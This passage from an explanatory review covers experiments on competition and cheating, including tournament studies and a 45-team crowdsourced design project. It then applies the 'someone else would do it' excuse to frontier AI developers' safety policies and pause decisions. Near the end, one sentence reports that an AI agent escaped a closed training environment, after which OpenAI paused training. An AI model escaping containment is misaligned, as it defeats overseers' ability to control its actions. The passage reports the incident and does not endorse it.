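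Deterrents clearly had more effect than excuses in Hillenbrand and Verrina's experiment, the only one of these to test prepared stories of both kinds. In the Amsterdam experiment, the balance between the two depended on whether anyone was watching. Danzer and Holzmann tested only excuses, and the replacement excuse had little more effect than the neutral facts. They point out an obvious reply to both excuses, that shops and airlines will eventually supply less if fewer people buy. Nobody has yet tested whether reading that reply would undo the effect of the excuse.

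## Cheating in tournaments as competition intensifies

Unlike a replaceable trader, a contestant who refuses to cheat protects a rival, who then has a better chance of winning the prize. The pressure to cheat comes from the risk of losing that prize.

Companies often award bonuses and promotions by contest because they expect this to make people work harder. Piest and Schreck (2020), in *Contests and unethical behavior in organizations*, warn that contests may also encourage people to get ahead by unethical means.

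### When cheating pays

Let *p* be the amount by which cheating raises a contestant's chance of winning, and *G* the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's. Let *F* be the expected penalty, and *k* the moral cost of cheating, in money. The contestant cheats if

*pG* > *F* + *k*.

For example, suppose the winner gets €20 and everyone else gets nothing. A cheat has a 5% chance of paying a €30 fine, so *F* is €1.50. One contestant's *k* is €8, so cheating costs this person €9.50 in total. Suppose also that the contestants are equally good, that a cheat always beats an honest contestant, and that a random draw decides between cheats. The table shows *pG*, the expected gain from cheating.

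| Contestants | No rival cheats | Each rival has a 20% chance of cheating | Each rival has a 50% chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €10.00 | €10.00 | €10.00 |
| 4 | €15.00 | €12.20 | €8.75 |
| 10 | €18.00 | €8.66 | €3.99 |

If all the rivals are honest, a larger field makes cheating more tempting, because an honest contestant is less likely to win. If each rival has a 20% chance of cheating, the gain from cheating is higher with four contestants than with two, but lowest with ten, because a cheat in a large field probably has to beat other cheats. Our contestant would cheat against one or three rivals but not against nine.

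A larger prize makes cheating more tempting if nothing else changes, but raising the winner's and the loser's prizes equally does not change *G*. Organisers may also police contests with large prizes more strictly. If the prize in the two-person contest doubled to €40 and the organisers began catching half of all cheats, the gain would be €20 and the cost €23, so our contestant would stop cheating.

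In the Bonn groups of eight, people who expected others to do harm had a better excuse for doing it themselves. Expecting rivals to cheat has a less certain effect. In a large contest, this expectation lowers the gain from cheating, but it may also lower *k*, because taking a prize from another cheater seems less unfair.

### Tournaments compared with piece rates

Most experiments compare a tournament with a piece rate, which pays people for each unit they report, whatever anyone else does. In *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?* (Schwieren and Weichselbaumer, 2007; journal version 2010), 65 students in Barcelona solved computer mazes for 30 minutes and wrote down how many they had solved. The piece rate was 30 cents per maze. In the tournament, students competed in groups of six, and only the one who reported the most mazes was paid for them, at €1.80 each. Students could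 cheat by overstating their score or using forbidden functions of the game, such as one that solved the maze automatically. Hidden software took a screenshot at every mouse click, so the researchers could identify the cheating later.

At the piece rate, 37.5% of the students cheated, compared with 42.4% in the tournament. With so few students, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −19 to +29 percentage points, so we can learn little from the experiment about the overall effect. The share who cheated rose from 29% to 59% among students who solved relatively few mazes and fell from 44% to 25% among the better players, though the fall could be due to chance. Women cheated more in the tournament than at the piece rate and men did not, but this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for skill.

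The result for weaker players is tentative because each of these subgroups had fewer than 20 students. Students who concentrated on cheating may also have solved fewer mazes and been classed as weaker players as a result. It is also unclear whether weaker players cheated to win, since only one person won a tournament by cheating. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer suggest that weaker players may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, or felt entitled to cheat in a system that gave them no fair chance.

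Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, found a clearer increase in cheating among 119 students in Queensland, who each worked both for a piece rate and in a tournament. They had five minutes to search 20 grids for pairs of numbers that added up to 10, though only ten of the grids contained such a pair. They then put their worksheets in a box and reported their own scores. Each reported solution earned A$1 at the piece rate. In the tournament, students were paired, and the one who reported more solutions earned A$2 for each while the other got nothing. At the piece rate, 45% of students overstated their score, compared with 63% in the tournament.

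The tournament also changed how much a lie could earn. At the piece rate, someone who solves four grids but claims six earns an extra A$2. In the tournament, the same lie adds A$12 if the partner reports five, A$4 if the partner reports three, and nothing if the partner reports ten. The tournament may therefore have led more students to lie because lying paid better, not because they wanted to beat someone.

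Students also lied more at the piece rate if they had worked under the tournament first. A tournament may therefore affect honesty in later work.

In the last round, students chose between the tournament and the piece rate. Of those who had lied under both kinds of pay, 40% chose the tournament, compared with 24% of those who had never lied. Students who said they expected others to be dishonest never chose it. A competitive profession could therefore contain many cheats partly because of who enters it. In this round, however, 66% of those who chose the tournament lied, compared with 59% of those who chose the piece rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some honest students also chose to compete, and they solved more grids than when the experimenters had made them compete.

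### Competing with the money held constant

In *Lying in competitive environments*, Dato, Feess and Nieken (2024) separated the effect of having a rival from the effect of the money. Participants in Britain and the United States rolled a die at home and reported the result online. A five or six counted as high and anything else as low. In the contest, the person with the higher report got £1.20 and the other got £0.20, and a random draw settled ties. Reporting high instead of low raised the chance of winning the larger prize by 50 percentage points whatever the rival reported, so a lie raised expected earnings by 50p.

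In a second condition, random draws replaced the rival's report, and a passive bystander received the prize the player did not. A third condition had the same draws and prizes but no other person. One third of honest reports would be high, so the excess over that share gives an estimate of how many people lied after a low roll, assuming nobody understated a high one.

| Who else the report affected | Reported high | Estimated share who lied after a low roll |
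|---|---|---|
| A rival who could also lie | 57.4% | 36% |
| A passive bystander | 49.6% | 24% |
| Nobody | 53.9% | 31% |

In the first two conditions, a lie had the same financial consequences for both people, but significantly more people reported high when they had a rival. Dato and colleagues attribute the difference to a desire to win. In their model, winning gives a contestant extra satisfaction worth *w*, and people count someone else's gains and losses at a fraction *φ* of their own. Someone lies if the moral cost of lying itself is below (1 − *φ*)(*G* + *w*)/2 in the contest, (1 − *φ*)*G*/2 with a bystander, and *G*/2 when alone.

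With *G* at £1, *w* at 40p and *φ* at 0.2, these limits are 56p, 40p and 50p. A person whose moral cost is 45p would lie to beat a rival or when alone, but not at a bystander's expense. Competition therefore adds the pleasure of winning, which is a reason to lie, and harm to the rival, which is a reason not to. The two nearly cancelled out in the experiment, where the 3.5-point difference between the contest and playing alone was not significant. This suggests that much of the extra cheating in ordinary tournaments could come from the higher financial stakes. Dato and colleagues think their experiment understates the desire to win, because people care more about winning at a task that requires skill than at rolling a die.

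An alternative explanation is that people feel less sympathy for a rival, who can also lie, than for a helpless bystander. Other participants rated the reports using Krupka and Weber's method, and they judged lying about equally inappropriate in every condition. These ratings are evidence against a difference in the norm between conditions, but they do not measure sympathy.

Whether the rival can cheat may also matter. *Competition, Information, and the Erosion of Morals* (2022) compared a piece rate with a two-player tournament over repeated die rolls and found more lying in the tournament. According to Dato and colleagues, this difference appeared only when both players could lie. They also cite Dannenberg and Khachatryan, who found that people lied about equally often whether or not their rival could lie.

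The evidence also conflicts on whether people are more willing to cheat a rival in some ways than in others. *The effects of competition on the nature of cheating behavior* (2015) reports that people were much more willing to exaggerate their own performance than to understate someone else's. But Benistant and Villeval, whose work Dato and colleagues review, found that people lied about as much to lower an opponent's score as to raise their own.

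### More rivals, bigger prizes and closer contests

Competition can intensify with more rivals, a wider prize gap or more closely matched contestants. The maze and grid experiments each compared a single tournament with a piece rate, so neither varied any of these factors. The maze tournament had six contestants and the grid tournament two, but the tasks and prizes also differed, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of how the number of rivals affects cheating.

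Feltovich (2019), discussed by Dato and colleagues, compared sellers who had no competitor with sellers who had one. Participants played firms and reported a private die roll that set their production costs, so they could lie to get a lower cost. Sellers with a competitor tended to lie more, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Financial gain cannot explain the increase, because a monopolist had more to gain from lying. Feltovich also varied how strongly the two sellers competed on price and found no clear difference in lying between weaker and stronger competition.

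In *Cheating to win*, Cartwright and Menezes (2014) used a model of misreporting at work to predict that few people will misreport when competition within a group is very weak or very strong, and that misreporting will peak in between. Their experiment supported this prediction. The €20 example shows one way this pattern can arise, because with a 20% chance of each rival cheating, the gain peaked at an intermediate number of contestants. A manager who reduced very intense competition to a moderate level could therefore increase cheating.

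The relation between cheating and the prize gap looks more consistent. Dato and colleagues cite an experiment by Conrads and colleagues in which people lied more as the gap widened, and one by Harbring and Irlenbusch in which people sabotaged one another more as it widened. The decision rule predicts both results when the chance of punishment stays the same.

People should cheat more in close contests, where a small lie can decide the outcome. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer suggest that this is why leading athletes take drugs, although the weaker players cheated more in their own experiment. Necker and Paetzel (2022), in *The Effect of Losing and Winning on Cheating and Effort*, tested the idea with 379 people in Hamburg, who competed in pairs in two rounds of a similar number-grid task. In the second round, some faced a random opponent and others faced someone with the same first-round result.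 Cheating did not differ significantly between the two groups. According to Dato and colleagues, however, the version published in 2023 reports that strong performers lied more when they learned that their opponents were also strong.

### After a win or a defeat

Schurr and Ritov reported in *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* (2016) that beating someone makes people more dishonest in a later, unrelated task. Students in Israel competed in pairs on a perception test, and the experimenters secretly chose the winners at random. The students then rolled two dice under a cup and took one shekel for each spot from a packet of 12, leaving the rest for another student. Honest players would take seven shekels on average. Winners took 8.75, according to Scientific American's *How Winning Leads to Cheating*, while losers took no more than expected by chance. Winning by luck or reaching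 a personal goal did not have this effect. Schurr and Ritov suggested that people who outperform others feel entitled to more.

In *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?* (2022), Colman, Pulford and colleagues criticised the small samples. In the experiment behind the main finding, only 23 students rolled the dice, and the comparison group of people who had not competed came from a separate study. Colman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 259 British students. They paid 25p per spot, so honest players would take 175p on average. Winners took 213p, losers 204p, and students who had not competed 203p, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

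The British winners overstated their rolls by about 1.5 spots, nearly as much as the Israeli winners, who overstated theirs by 1.75. The replication failed because the other participants cheated too. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between winners and losers runs from −12p to +30p. In Israel the gap was at least 1.75 spots, or 44p at the British rate, so chance is unlikely to explain why the two results differ. Colman and colleagues also found no significant effect of winning or losing in an online experiment in which 275 students reported coin flips.

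*The effect of contest participation and contest outcome on subsequent prosocial behavior* fits the original finding better, since winners divided resources less generously than losers. But these divisions were hypothetical, and a person can be ungenerous without being dishonest.

Other experiments found that losers cheat more. In Necker and Paetzel's contests, each winner earned €7.50 and each loser €2.50. People who lost the first round cheated more in the second, while winners tended to cheat less. The pattern was similar when winners also received a plastic gold medal in front of the group. This result and Schurr and Ritov's could both be right, because Necker and Paetzel's participants were cheating in another round of the same contest, whereas Schurr and Ritov's winners had moved on to a game of chance.

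*Does competition make us less moral?*, published in The Conversation, describes a similar pattern. It was written by a member of one of the 45 teams whose pooled experiments found a small harmful effect of competition. In that team's experiment, only the losers of a number-guessing game became more dishonest afterwards, with an effect size of 0.34. The honesty game that followed was not a contest, so the losers did not lie to beat anyone. The team found this effect while exploring its data, so it needs a fresh test. If it is real, losing probably made lying feel less wrong to them, perhaps because they felt they deserved compensation.

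### Competing as a team

Zhu, Zheng and Hu (2023), in *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition*, compared contests between individuals with contests between teams of three in two experiments, with 132 and 120 Chinese students. Everyone first won or lost a round, on merit in the first experiment and by chance in the second. They then faced the same opponents in a second round. They had a minute to find four-character idioms in a table of 200 characters, with a bonus of 15 yuan for winning. The table contained only two idioms, both easy to see, so the researchers could measure how much people exaggerated.

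| Average number of idioms each person over-reported | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals who had lost | 3.14 | 4.60 |
| Individuals who had won | 1.29 | 2.15 |
| Team members who had lost | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| Team members who had won | 0.72 | 1.63 |

Zhu and colleagues call the difference between individual losers and winners significant, although it narrowly misses the usual threshold in both experiments (p = 0.058 and 0.057). Finding it twice makes it more credible. They found no significant difference between winning and losing teams, but they did not show that losing affects teams and individuals differently.

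In both experiments, each team member exaggerated less than a person competing alone, but the three members of a team together exaggerated more. Teams reported a total of about 2.6 false idioms in the first experiment, compared with 2.2 for individuals, and about 5.3 compared with 3.4 in the second. Members may have exaggerated less because of the decision rule, since someone who expects teammates to exaggerate may gain little by adding more false idioms.

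Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that confidence in a team reduces the temptation to cheat. In the second experiment, members with more confidence in their team's ability over-reported less, but those who identified more strongly with the team over-reported more. A survey of 159 bank employees also linked confidence to less willingness to act unethically for the employer, but it relied on self-reports.

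Other experiments suggest that belonging to a group makes people less honest. Dato and colleagues summarise one by Conrads and colleagues, in which people lied more often when pairs reported separately and split their combined earnings than when each person was paid individually. Dannenberg and Khachatryan found that groups lied more than individuals, and that the difference was larger under competition.

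## Forty-five teams test whether competition harms moral behaviour

Experiments on tournaments have produced conflicting results about when competition makes people less honest. They also differ in the task, the prize, the number of rivals and who loses from a lie, so it is hard to tell why the results conflict. To address this problem, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked 45 independent teams to each design an experiment to answer the question "Does competition affect moral behavior?" They ran all the designs in the same two weeks with participants from the same pool. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, but the effect varied widely between designs.

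### How the project worked

The organisers filed a plan for the study on 28 April 2021, before inviting any teams, according to the project's website (Many Designs, *Competition and Moral Behavior*). They added the exact hypotheses and tests after receiving the designs but before collecting data.

Ninety-five teams of one or two researchers submitted a design, and a computer script drew 50 of them at random. Four of those teams never delivered their software, and one design could not run on Prolific, the website through which the organisers recruited participants. That left 45 designs. Each had to compare a competition condition with a control condition, pay participants according to their choices and avoid deception. The teams otherwise decided for themselves what counted as competition and moral behaviour.

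| Task | What competition added | Measure of moral behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Solve puzzles for five minutes and report the score, for 10p per puzzle | A 70p bonus for reporting more than another participant | How far people overstated their score |
| Move sliders to their midpoint | £10 for the best of 25 people | How much of 50p people gave to charity |
| Turn words into numbers | Symbolic medals for rank in a group of four | Whether people paid a little to raise or lower the others' earnings |

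In January 2022, the organisers randomly assigned people to the 90 conditions, and 18,123 completed the experiment, about 400 per design. Because assignment was random, differences between the participants could not explain why one design showed harm and another did not.

The project also avoided selective publication. Suppose competition had no effect and 100 teams tested it separately. About five would find a significant difference by chance, and if journals published mainly those five, pooling the published results would show an effect that did not exist. Huber and colleagues had committed to including every design regardless of its result, and each team had registered its analysis in advance. The organisers analysed the data twice, once as each team had registered and once with a uniform method.

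Researchers who register a study can still pick its design because they expect it to produce a result. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, call this "design hacking" and warn that researchers can do it by trying out several versions first. The teams had little reason to do so, because they became co-authors whatever their results.

### A small average effect

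Huber and colleagues estimate an average effect of *d* = −0.085 (95% confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022) from the teams' own analyses and −0.086 from the uniform method. The minus sign means people behaved worse under competition. The organisers had set a strict threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.005) and called anything between that and the usual 0.05 "suggestive". The uniform estimate passes the strict threshold (p = 0.004) and the estimate from the teams' own analyses narrowly misses it (p = 0.008), but this difference has no practical importance.

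An effect of 0.085 standard deviations is small. If 40% of people cheat when they are not competing, about 44% would cheat under competition. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome at that rate is about 0.49, so the increase is about four percentage points (0.085 × 0.49). The confidence interval corresponds to an increase of one to seven points. In the 2013 mouse experiment, the gap between the bilateral market and individual choice was 26 points, or a *d* of roughly 0.54.

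The true average may be slightly smaller still. In four designs, the share of people who dropped out differed between the competition and control groups, which can distort the comparison if those who dropped out were unusually honest or dishonest. For the other 41 designs, the estimated effect is −0.063.

Individually, eight designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition harms moral behaviour, and two that it improves moral behaviour. If competition never had any effect, chance alone would produce about one of each. The other 35 designs were inconclusive, which is unsurprising because an experiment with 400 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 or more.

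### How much the true effect varies

The forty-five experiments would give different results even if competition had the same true effect in all of them, because each tested different people. In an experiment with 400 participants, the standard error is about 0.11, so chance alone would put nearly all the estimates within about 0.21 of the average.

The 45 estimates were more spread out than chance would explain. To measure this, Huber and colleagues divided each estimate's distance from the average by that estimate's standard error, squared the results and added them up. Chance alone would give a total of about 44, but the actual total was 181. About three quarters of the variation, (181 − 44)/181, therefore reflects real differences between the designs, which is called design heterogeneity. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.185.

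If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

−0.085 ± 1.96 × 0.185, or from about −0.45 to +0.28.

An effect of zero is 0.085/0.185 = 0.46 standard deviations above the average, and 32% of a normal distribution lies above that point. Competition would therefore improve behaviour in about a third of designs, even if the researchers tested an unlimited number of people.

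| True effect of competition | Share of designs |
|---|---|
| Harm of 0.2 or more | 27% |
| Harm of less than 0.2 | 41% |
| Benefit of less than 0.2 | 26% |
| Benefit of 0.2 or more | 6% |

By convention, researchers call a *d* of 0.2 small. Even when the average effect is below that, a sizeable minority of designs can have larger effects. Replication Index's *Mindful Meta-Analysis* (2025) makes this point about research on nudges, which are small changes in how people see a choice. In one analysis it reports, the average effect of nudging was only 0.07 after correcting for selective publication, yet about 40% of the true effects were above 0.2.

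The share of designs in which competition helps is uncertain. The confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.147 to 0.259, which puts the share between 28% and 37%. The normal distribution may also fit badly. It implies that about 12 designs should have shown at least suggestive evidence of harm and about four of benefit, but the actual numbers were eight and two. A few extreme designs may account for much of the spread.

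### Cheating, giving and the quality of the designs

After reviewers asked for further analyses, Huber and colleagues looked for design features that might explain the differences. The table uses figures from their slides on the project. It gives the estimated effect for each kind of moral behaviour, holding two other design features constant.

| Measure | Designs | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
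|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or deception | 23 | −0.14 | −0.23 to −0.05 |
| Donations to charity | 9 | 0.00 | −0.14 to +0.14 |
| Generosity to other participants | 9 | +0.04 | −0.12 to +0.20 |
| Other | 4 | −0.22 | −0.44 to +0.01 |

There is only weak evidence that competition makes people cheat but does not affect their generosity. The difference between the four groups had a p-value of 0.076 with the teams' analyses and 0.044 with the uniform method, and the researchers had not planned the comparison.

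In 26 designs, bad behaviour, such as overstating a score, could help people win. In the other 19 it could not, for example because people decided how much to give after the contest. If people behaved badly under competition only in order to win, the harm should appear only in the first group. The estimated effects were similar in both groups, between −0.07 and −0.10. Both estimates are imprecise, but competing may also affect how people behave when behaving badly cannot help them win. Designs with prize money did not show more harm than those without it.

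Together, these features explain only 3% of the variation in true effects, or 6% with the uniform method. The
variation isn't necessarily random, though. Huber and colleagues cite a simulation by Breznau and colleagues in which results depended entirely on 23 known choices about how to analyse a dataset. A statistical model with all 23 choices still explained only 16% of the variation, because the effect of each choice depended on the others.

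Before the experiments ran, each team also rated ten other designs on how informative they would be. The ratings were not associated with effect size. According to the slides, though, when the organisers split the designs into halves by rating, the worse-rated half showed a clear effect (*d* = −0.132, p = 0.008) and the better-rated half did not (*d* = −0.043, p = 0.159).

The figures don't establish that good experiments find no harm, though that could be the case. A rough confidence interval for the better half runs from −0.10 to +0.02, which includes the overall average of −0.085. The gap between the halves is 0.09 with a standard error of about 0.06, so it could easily be due to chance. True effects varied less among the better designs, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.21.

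### What one experiment can show

Suppose a researcher runs one of the 45 designs with 400 people to find out whether competition harms moral behaviour in general. The result is uncertain because of who takes part (a standard error of 0.108) and which design the researcher picked (a standard deviation of 0.169 with the uniform method). Together they give √(0.108² + 0.169²) = 0.20, nearly double the standard error that researchers normally report. Huber and colleagues calculate that the result would fall between −0.48 and +0.31 in 95% of cases. With unlimited participants, the range would still be −0.42 to +0.25, because the uncertainty from the choice of design would remain.

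Holzmeister and colleagues calculate how this affects the reliability of a significant result. In their example, 30 of 100 general claims are true, and each claim is tested in one experiment with a 90% chance of detecting a true effect. If the choice of design made no difference, the experiments would produce significant results for 27 true claims and about 3.5 false ones, so 88.5% of the significant results would be right. If the choice of design doubles the uncertainty, they produce significant results for about 22 true claims and 23 false ones, so only 49.2% are right. Many of those 23 errors would be real effects in the particular design that do not hold on average across designs.

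This matters for disputes in which each side relies on its own experiment. Two designs drawn at random from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.169 would have true effects about 0.19 apart on average, more than twice the average effect of competition. The Zurich and Amsterdam experiments reached different conclusions about whether trading one unit at a time erodes morals, and both could be right about their own markets. However, Huber and colleagues measured how much the effect of competition varies, and the effect of being replaceable might vary more or less.

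### Whether the average means anything

A member of one of the 45 teams wrote in The Conversation that the question may be "too general to answer properly without a particular context". The behavioural scientists behind the blog Data Colada make a similar criticism of meta-analyses that pool studies with different treatments or outcomes. In *Meaningless Means #3* (2023), they argue that even dishonesty experiments in which people privately flip a coin and report the result can be too different to average. They do not discuss the 45 designs, but their criticism applies to this project, which averaged overstated puzzle scores with gifts to charity.

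Huber and colleagues defend their broad question by noting that earlier researchers asked equally broad ones. Falk and Szech asked whether market interaction erodes moral values, not whether a double auction makes people more likely to kill a mouse. That is a fair answer to anyone who draws a general conclusion from a single design. But the average of −0.085 depends on what the teams chose to measure, so it isn't the effect of competition in any particular setting. If 23 teams had studied generosity and nine had studied cheating, the same estimates for each kind of behaviour would have averaged about −0.03.

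Researchers also disagree about how much results depend on who takes part. Holzmeister and colleagues compared many studies and found that results usually varied much less between groups of participants than between designs. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, call this finding puzzling and argue that it depends on which populations researchers sample. Holzmeister and colleagues had acknowledged that their studies mostly used students from Western countries. The critics' argument is strong for markets, because buyers in Zurich chose the less harmful product about three times as often as buyers in Shanghai in the same experiment.

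### Other studies with many designs

By 2024, Holzmeister and colleagues knew of only one other project that had isolated design heterogeneity in this way. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), Landy and colleagues had several teams write materials to test five psychology hypotheses on more than 15,000 participants. For four of the five, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions. The teams' skill explained almost none of the variation. The standard deviation of true effects across designs was typically about 0.4, more than twice the figure in the competition study, perhaps because Huber and colleagues set stricter rules for the designs.

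Holzknecht, Schwaiger and colleagues (2026) found less variation in a later project, *Fifty-five Crowd-Sourced Designs Assessing Carbon Pricing Support*, which tested 55 ways of persuading almost 20,000 Americans to support a price on carbon emissions. In one, participants wrote a letter to future generations and could then donate to a climate group. The average effects were between 0.04 and 0.08, or 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.12. The averages were so small that even with this modest spread, some designs would reduce support, about 27% of them if the average is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.10.

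The teams had expected much larger effects, from their own designs and each other's. Schwaiger, Holzknecht and colleagues' *Collective Evidence on Behavioral Interventions Targeting Carbon Pricing Support* (2025), an earlier presentation of the results, reports that the teams' ratings of one another's designs did not predict which designs would work.

### What the 45 designs left out

The stakes in the competition project were low. Participants received £1.30 for taking part, plus an expected bonus averaging at most £1.70, for no more than 15 minutes' work. They competed online against anonymous strangers, and the rules excluded any design that risked physical or psychological harm. Huber and colleagues warn that laboratory or field experiments might give different results, and that people may care more about the outcome when they know their rivals.

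The project also provides little evidence about the replacement excuse. The organisers did not record whether anyone else could do the harmful act if a participant refused. In all three designs in the first table, the participant's own choice decided whether a score was honest or how much money somebody received. The software could bring together only two or four people at a time, so no team could have run a live ten-trader market like the one in Amsterdam. The small average effect therefore does not conflict with the large effect that Ziegler and colleagues found when they made every trader replaceable.

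Huber and colleagues suggest that researchers vary features systematically to learn which ones matter, instead of relying on differences that happen to arise between teams. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) takes this approach to games in which people contribute to a common fund and may punish one another. The researchers first ran 335 games with 3,618 people, choosing the group size, the number of rounds and other features so that the games covered the possible combinations evenly. They then ran 417 more games with 3,482 people to validate the results. A similar study of the replacement excuse could vary the number of possible replacements, the payment, the size of the harm and whether people see others act first.

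## How far the findings apply to frontier AI developers

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face very different choices from a student in Bonn deciding between €10 and a mouse's life. They have only a few rivals, the stakes are far larger, and the harm is uncertain. But people in these companies make an argument much like the replacement excuse. They say that if one company stopped, others would carry on, and some add that the others would be less careful.

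### What developers have said and promised

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models, said in May 2023 that he regretted his life's work because people could misuse it. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). Hinton used the excuse to ease regret about past work, whereas most of the experiments measure whether it changes a choice.

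OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for handling severe risks from its models. Under the April 2025 update, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

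The condition about overall risk limits the excuse to cases where it is roughly true. In the illustrative model, OpenAI would have to find that (1 − *r*)*c*, the felt cost of the harm its own choice adds, is close to zero. However, OpenAI makes this judgement itself and benefits from finding that the condition is met. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to its new model, Astra, and linked to the April 2025 update.

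*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy set out the protections required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. That commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, but Anthropic dropped it in the new version it announced in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

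Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, gives the full reasoning. If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do safety research or benefit the public. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The company now makes specific commitments only for certain situations. The first two rows below concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

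| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
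| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. But the policy leaves the decision open in the case described in the last row, where the replacement excuse is most plausible. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought that withdrawing a promise openly was more honest than breaking it silently later.

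Anthropic's reasoning combines the replacement excuse with a worry about falling behind. Anthropic argues first that less careful developers would set the pace. Boris Johnson made the same kind of argument about arms sales, that the replacement would do more harm. Anthropic also argues that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. That is a concern about the company's own position, like a contestant's "I would have lost otherwise". It matters to the public only if the company's later research would protect people, so the two claims need different evidence.

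### Calls to slow down together

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for a slower race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. He also wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". A few days earlier, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had reported a similar wish at OpenAI.

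On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind. Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

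In OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also defend competition, arguing that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, so they are asking for competition to continue within limits.

OpenAI has also stopped some work without waiting for an agreement. In August 2026, it paused some frontier training, while Anthropic saw no need to pause (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons for concern a security incident involving Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. In September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive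 cost".

These pauses show that a company will sometimes hold back even when rivals could overtake it. But they followed incidents in OpenAI's own systems that threatened the company as well as the public, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if only outsiders were at risk.

### A pause that buys a few months

In the Bonn groups of eight, the mice were killed if one participant consented, and a second consent made no difference. But a rival that replaces an AI company usually needs time to catch up, so the company's decision can make a difference for a while even if the company is replaceable in the long run.

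Suppose a company is about to build a model with a dangerous capability, and its closest rival is *L* months behind. If the company pauses for *P* months, the capability arrives later by *P* or *L* months, whichever is shorter. With a three-month lead, a six-month pause delays the capability by only three months.

To see whether the pause is worthwhile, suppose also that the risk of a catastrophe is 10% if this company builds the model now. If the rival builds it first, the risk is 14%, because its safeguards are weaker. Each month of delay lowers either figure by half a percentage point, as researchers improve safety methods and governments prepare.

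| Lead over the rival | Delay from a six-month pause | Risk after a six-month pause | Risk if the company resumes just before the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 7% | 7% |

With a lead of one or three months, a six-month pause raises the risk above 10%, which is consistent with Anthropic's argument. But under the same assumptions, a shorter pause is better in both cases. A developer that might be overtaken therefore has a reason to resume when its rival gets close, but not to refuse to pause at all. Anthropic's commitment to delay until it loses its lead follows the same logic.

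The size of the lead is hard to know, though. If leads of one, three and six months are equally likely, a one-month pause reduces the risk to 9.5%, but a three-month pause raises it to about 10.2% and a six-month pause to 11%. Reliable information about rivals would therefore let a careful company pause for longer. Anthropic's clause commits it to delay only when there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model.

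The result depends most on how much less careful the rival is. If the rival were just as careful, the six-month pause would reduce the risk at every lead, to 9.5%, 8.5% and 7%. An executive who wants to justify going ahead therefore has a reason to believe that competitors are less careful.

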